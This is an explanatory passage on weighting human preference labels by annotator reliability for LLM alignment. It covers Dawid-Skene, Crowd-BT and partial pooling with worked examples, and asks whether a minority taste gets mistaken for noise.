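A developer who knows which annotator cast each vote can give some votes more weight than others. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining observers' reports, assumes that each item has one true answer. It alternates between estimating the answers from the annotators' reliability and estimating their reliability from the answers.

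Suppose Maria, Priya, Sam and Tom judge ten comparisons. They are unanimous on six. Tom is outvoted three to one on three, including the running example, and Maria is outvoted on one. A simplified round, with one accuracy figure per person, goes as follows:

1. Use the vote shares as starting probabilities. The majority's answer is right with probability 1 on the unanimous comparisons and 0.75 on the others.
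2. Average the probability that each person's answers were right. Tom gets (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.75. Maria gets 0.85, and Priya and Sam get 0.90 each.
3. Recalculate the answer to the running example. If A is right, the probability of these four votes is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.172. If B is right, it is 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.0011. Assuming that A and B were equally likely beforehand, A is right with probability 0.993.

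In the next round, Tom's accuracy falls to 0.70. The votes have not changed, but the estimate for A has risen from 0.75 to 0.993. If the developer used 0.993 as a soft label, the target margin would be 5.0 instead of 1.10. Assuming a single true answer therefore brings back most of the majority label's overconfidence.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the full method to preference data. They estimate how often each annotator answers A, B or tie for each possible true answer, which distinguishes annotators who avoid taking sides from those who guess. They drop comparisons whose estimated answer is a tie and give the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. At their standard setting, with equally reliable annotators, a 3–1 vote counts about two-thirds as much as a unanimous one.

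For a Llama-3 model trained on MultiPref with DPO, this method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the weights. The method also raised the share of comparisons classified as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the gain may come from dropping more disputed comparisons.

The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because that dataset has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for each comparison as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on. NVIDIA added the later annotators mainly where the first three disagreed, so differences between these artificial annotators probably reflect which comparisons they received. The method still improved most results, which suggests it can help without identifying any real annotator's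 reliability.

Other methods build reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. Crowd-BT, from 2013, assumes that an annotator with reliability β chooses A with probability

β σ(Δ) + (1 − β) σ(−Δ)

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adopts a later variant that uses σ(βΔ) instead. Crowd-BT suits an annotator who sometimes clicks without reading, because someone with a β of 0.7 never chooses the better response more than 70% of the time, however obvious the comparison. The variant suits someone who misses subtle differences. With a β of 0.5, an annotator chooses the better response 63% of the time at a margin of 1.10 and 92% at a margin of 5.

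Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set its initial reliability estimates. Shejole and colleagues estimate rewards and reliability together without such questions, and report that their method withstands many annotators who answer at random or even deliberately wrongly. They also have to fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving every annotator's reliability β leaves the predictions unchanged.

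Reliability estimates are poor for people who have labelled little. Huang and colleagues found that most of MultiPref's apparently unreliable annotators had simply judged very few comparisons. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, uses a standard remedy called partial pooling. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average and gives that person's own data a weight of

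τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. If annotators' rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 15 points, someone with 10 labels gets a weight of about 0.47 and someone with 200 gets 0.95.

### When a minority taste looks like unreliability

In the worked example, Tom's accuracy falls because he disagrees with the others, whatever his reason. If A is the short answer in all three comparisons he lost, he may simply prefer longer answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects more generally to treating annotators purely as "noisy sensors of an objective truth" and proposes treating how to combine their labels as a problem of social choice, as in voting.

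A model can allow for a known taste by giving each annotator a personal adjustment. BARP, a 2024 method that Shejole and colleagues describe, adds a term for how much an annotator favours a group of items. If the groups are long and short answers, Tom might have an adjustment of 2.2 in favour of long ones. The shared margin of 1.10 for the short answer then becomes −1.10 for him, and the model gives him a 75% chance of choosing the long one. The model now treats his votes as evidence of his taste rather than as errors, but the developer has to know in advance that length matters.

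Checking whether annotators give the same answer when a comparison is repeated doesn't require that knowledge. If Tom's accuracy of 0.70 came from random slips, he would match his own earlier answers in only about 12 of 20 repeats. If it came from a stable taste for long answers or a stable misreading of the instructions, he should match nearly all 20. A developer could then give less weight only to annotators who contradict themselves.

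Some inconsistency in labels is worth keeping in the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They distinguish a weak preference from having no preference, and from answers that change with irrelevant features such as wording or order.
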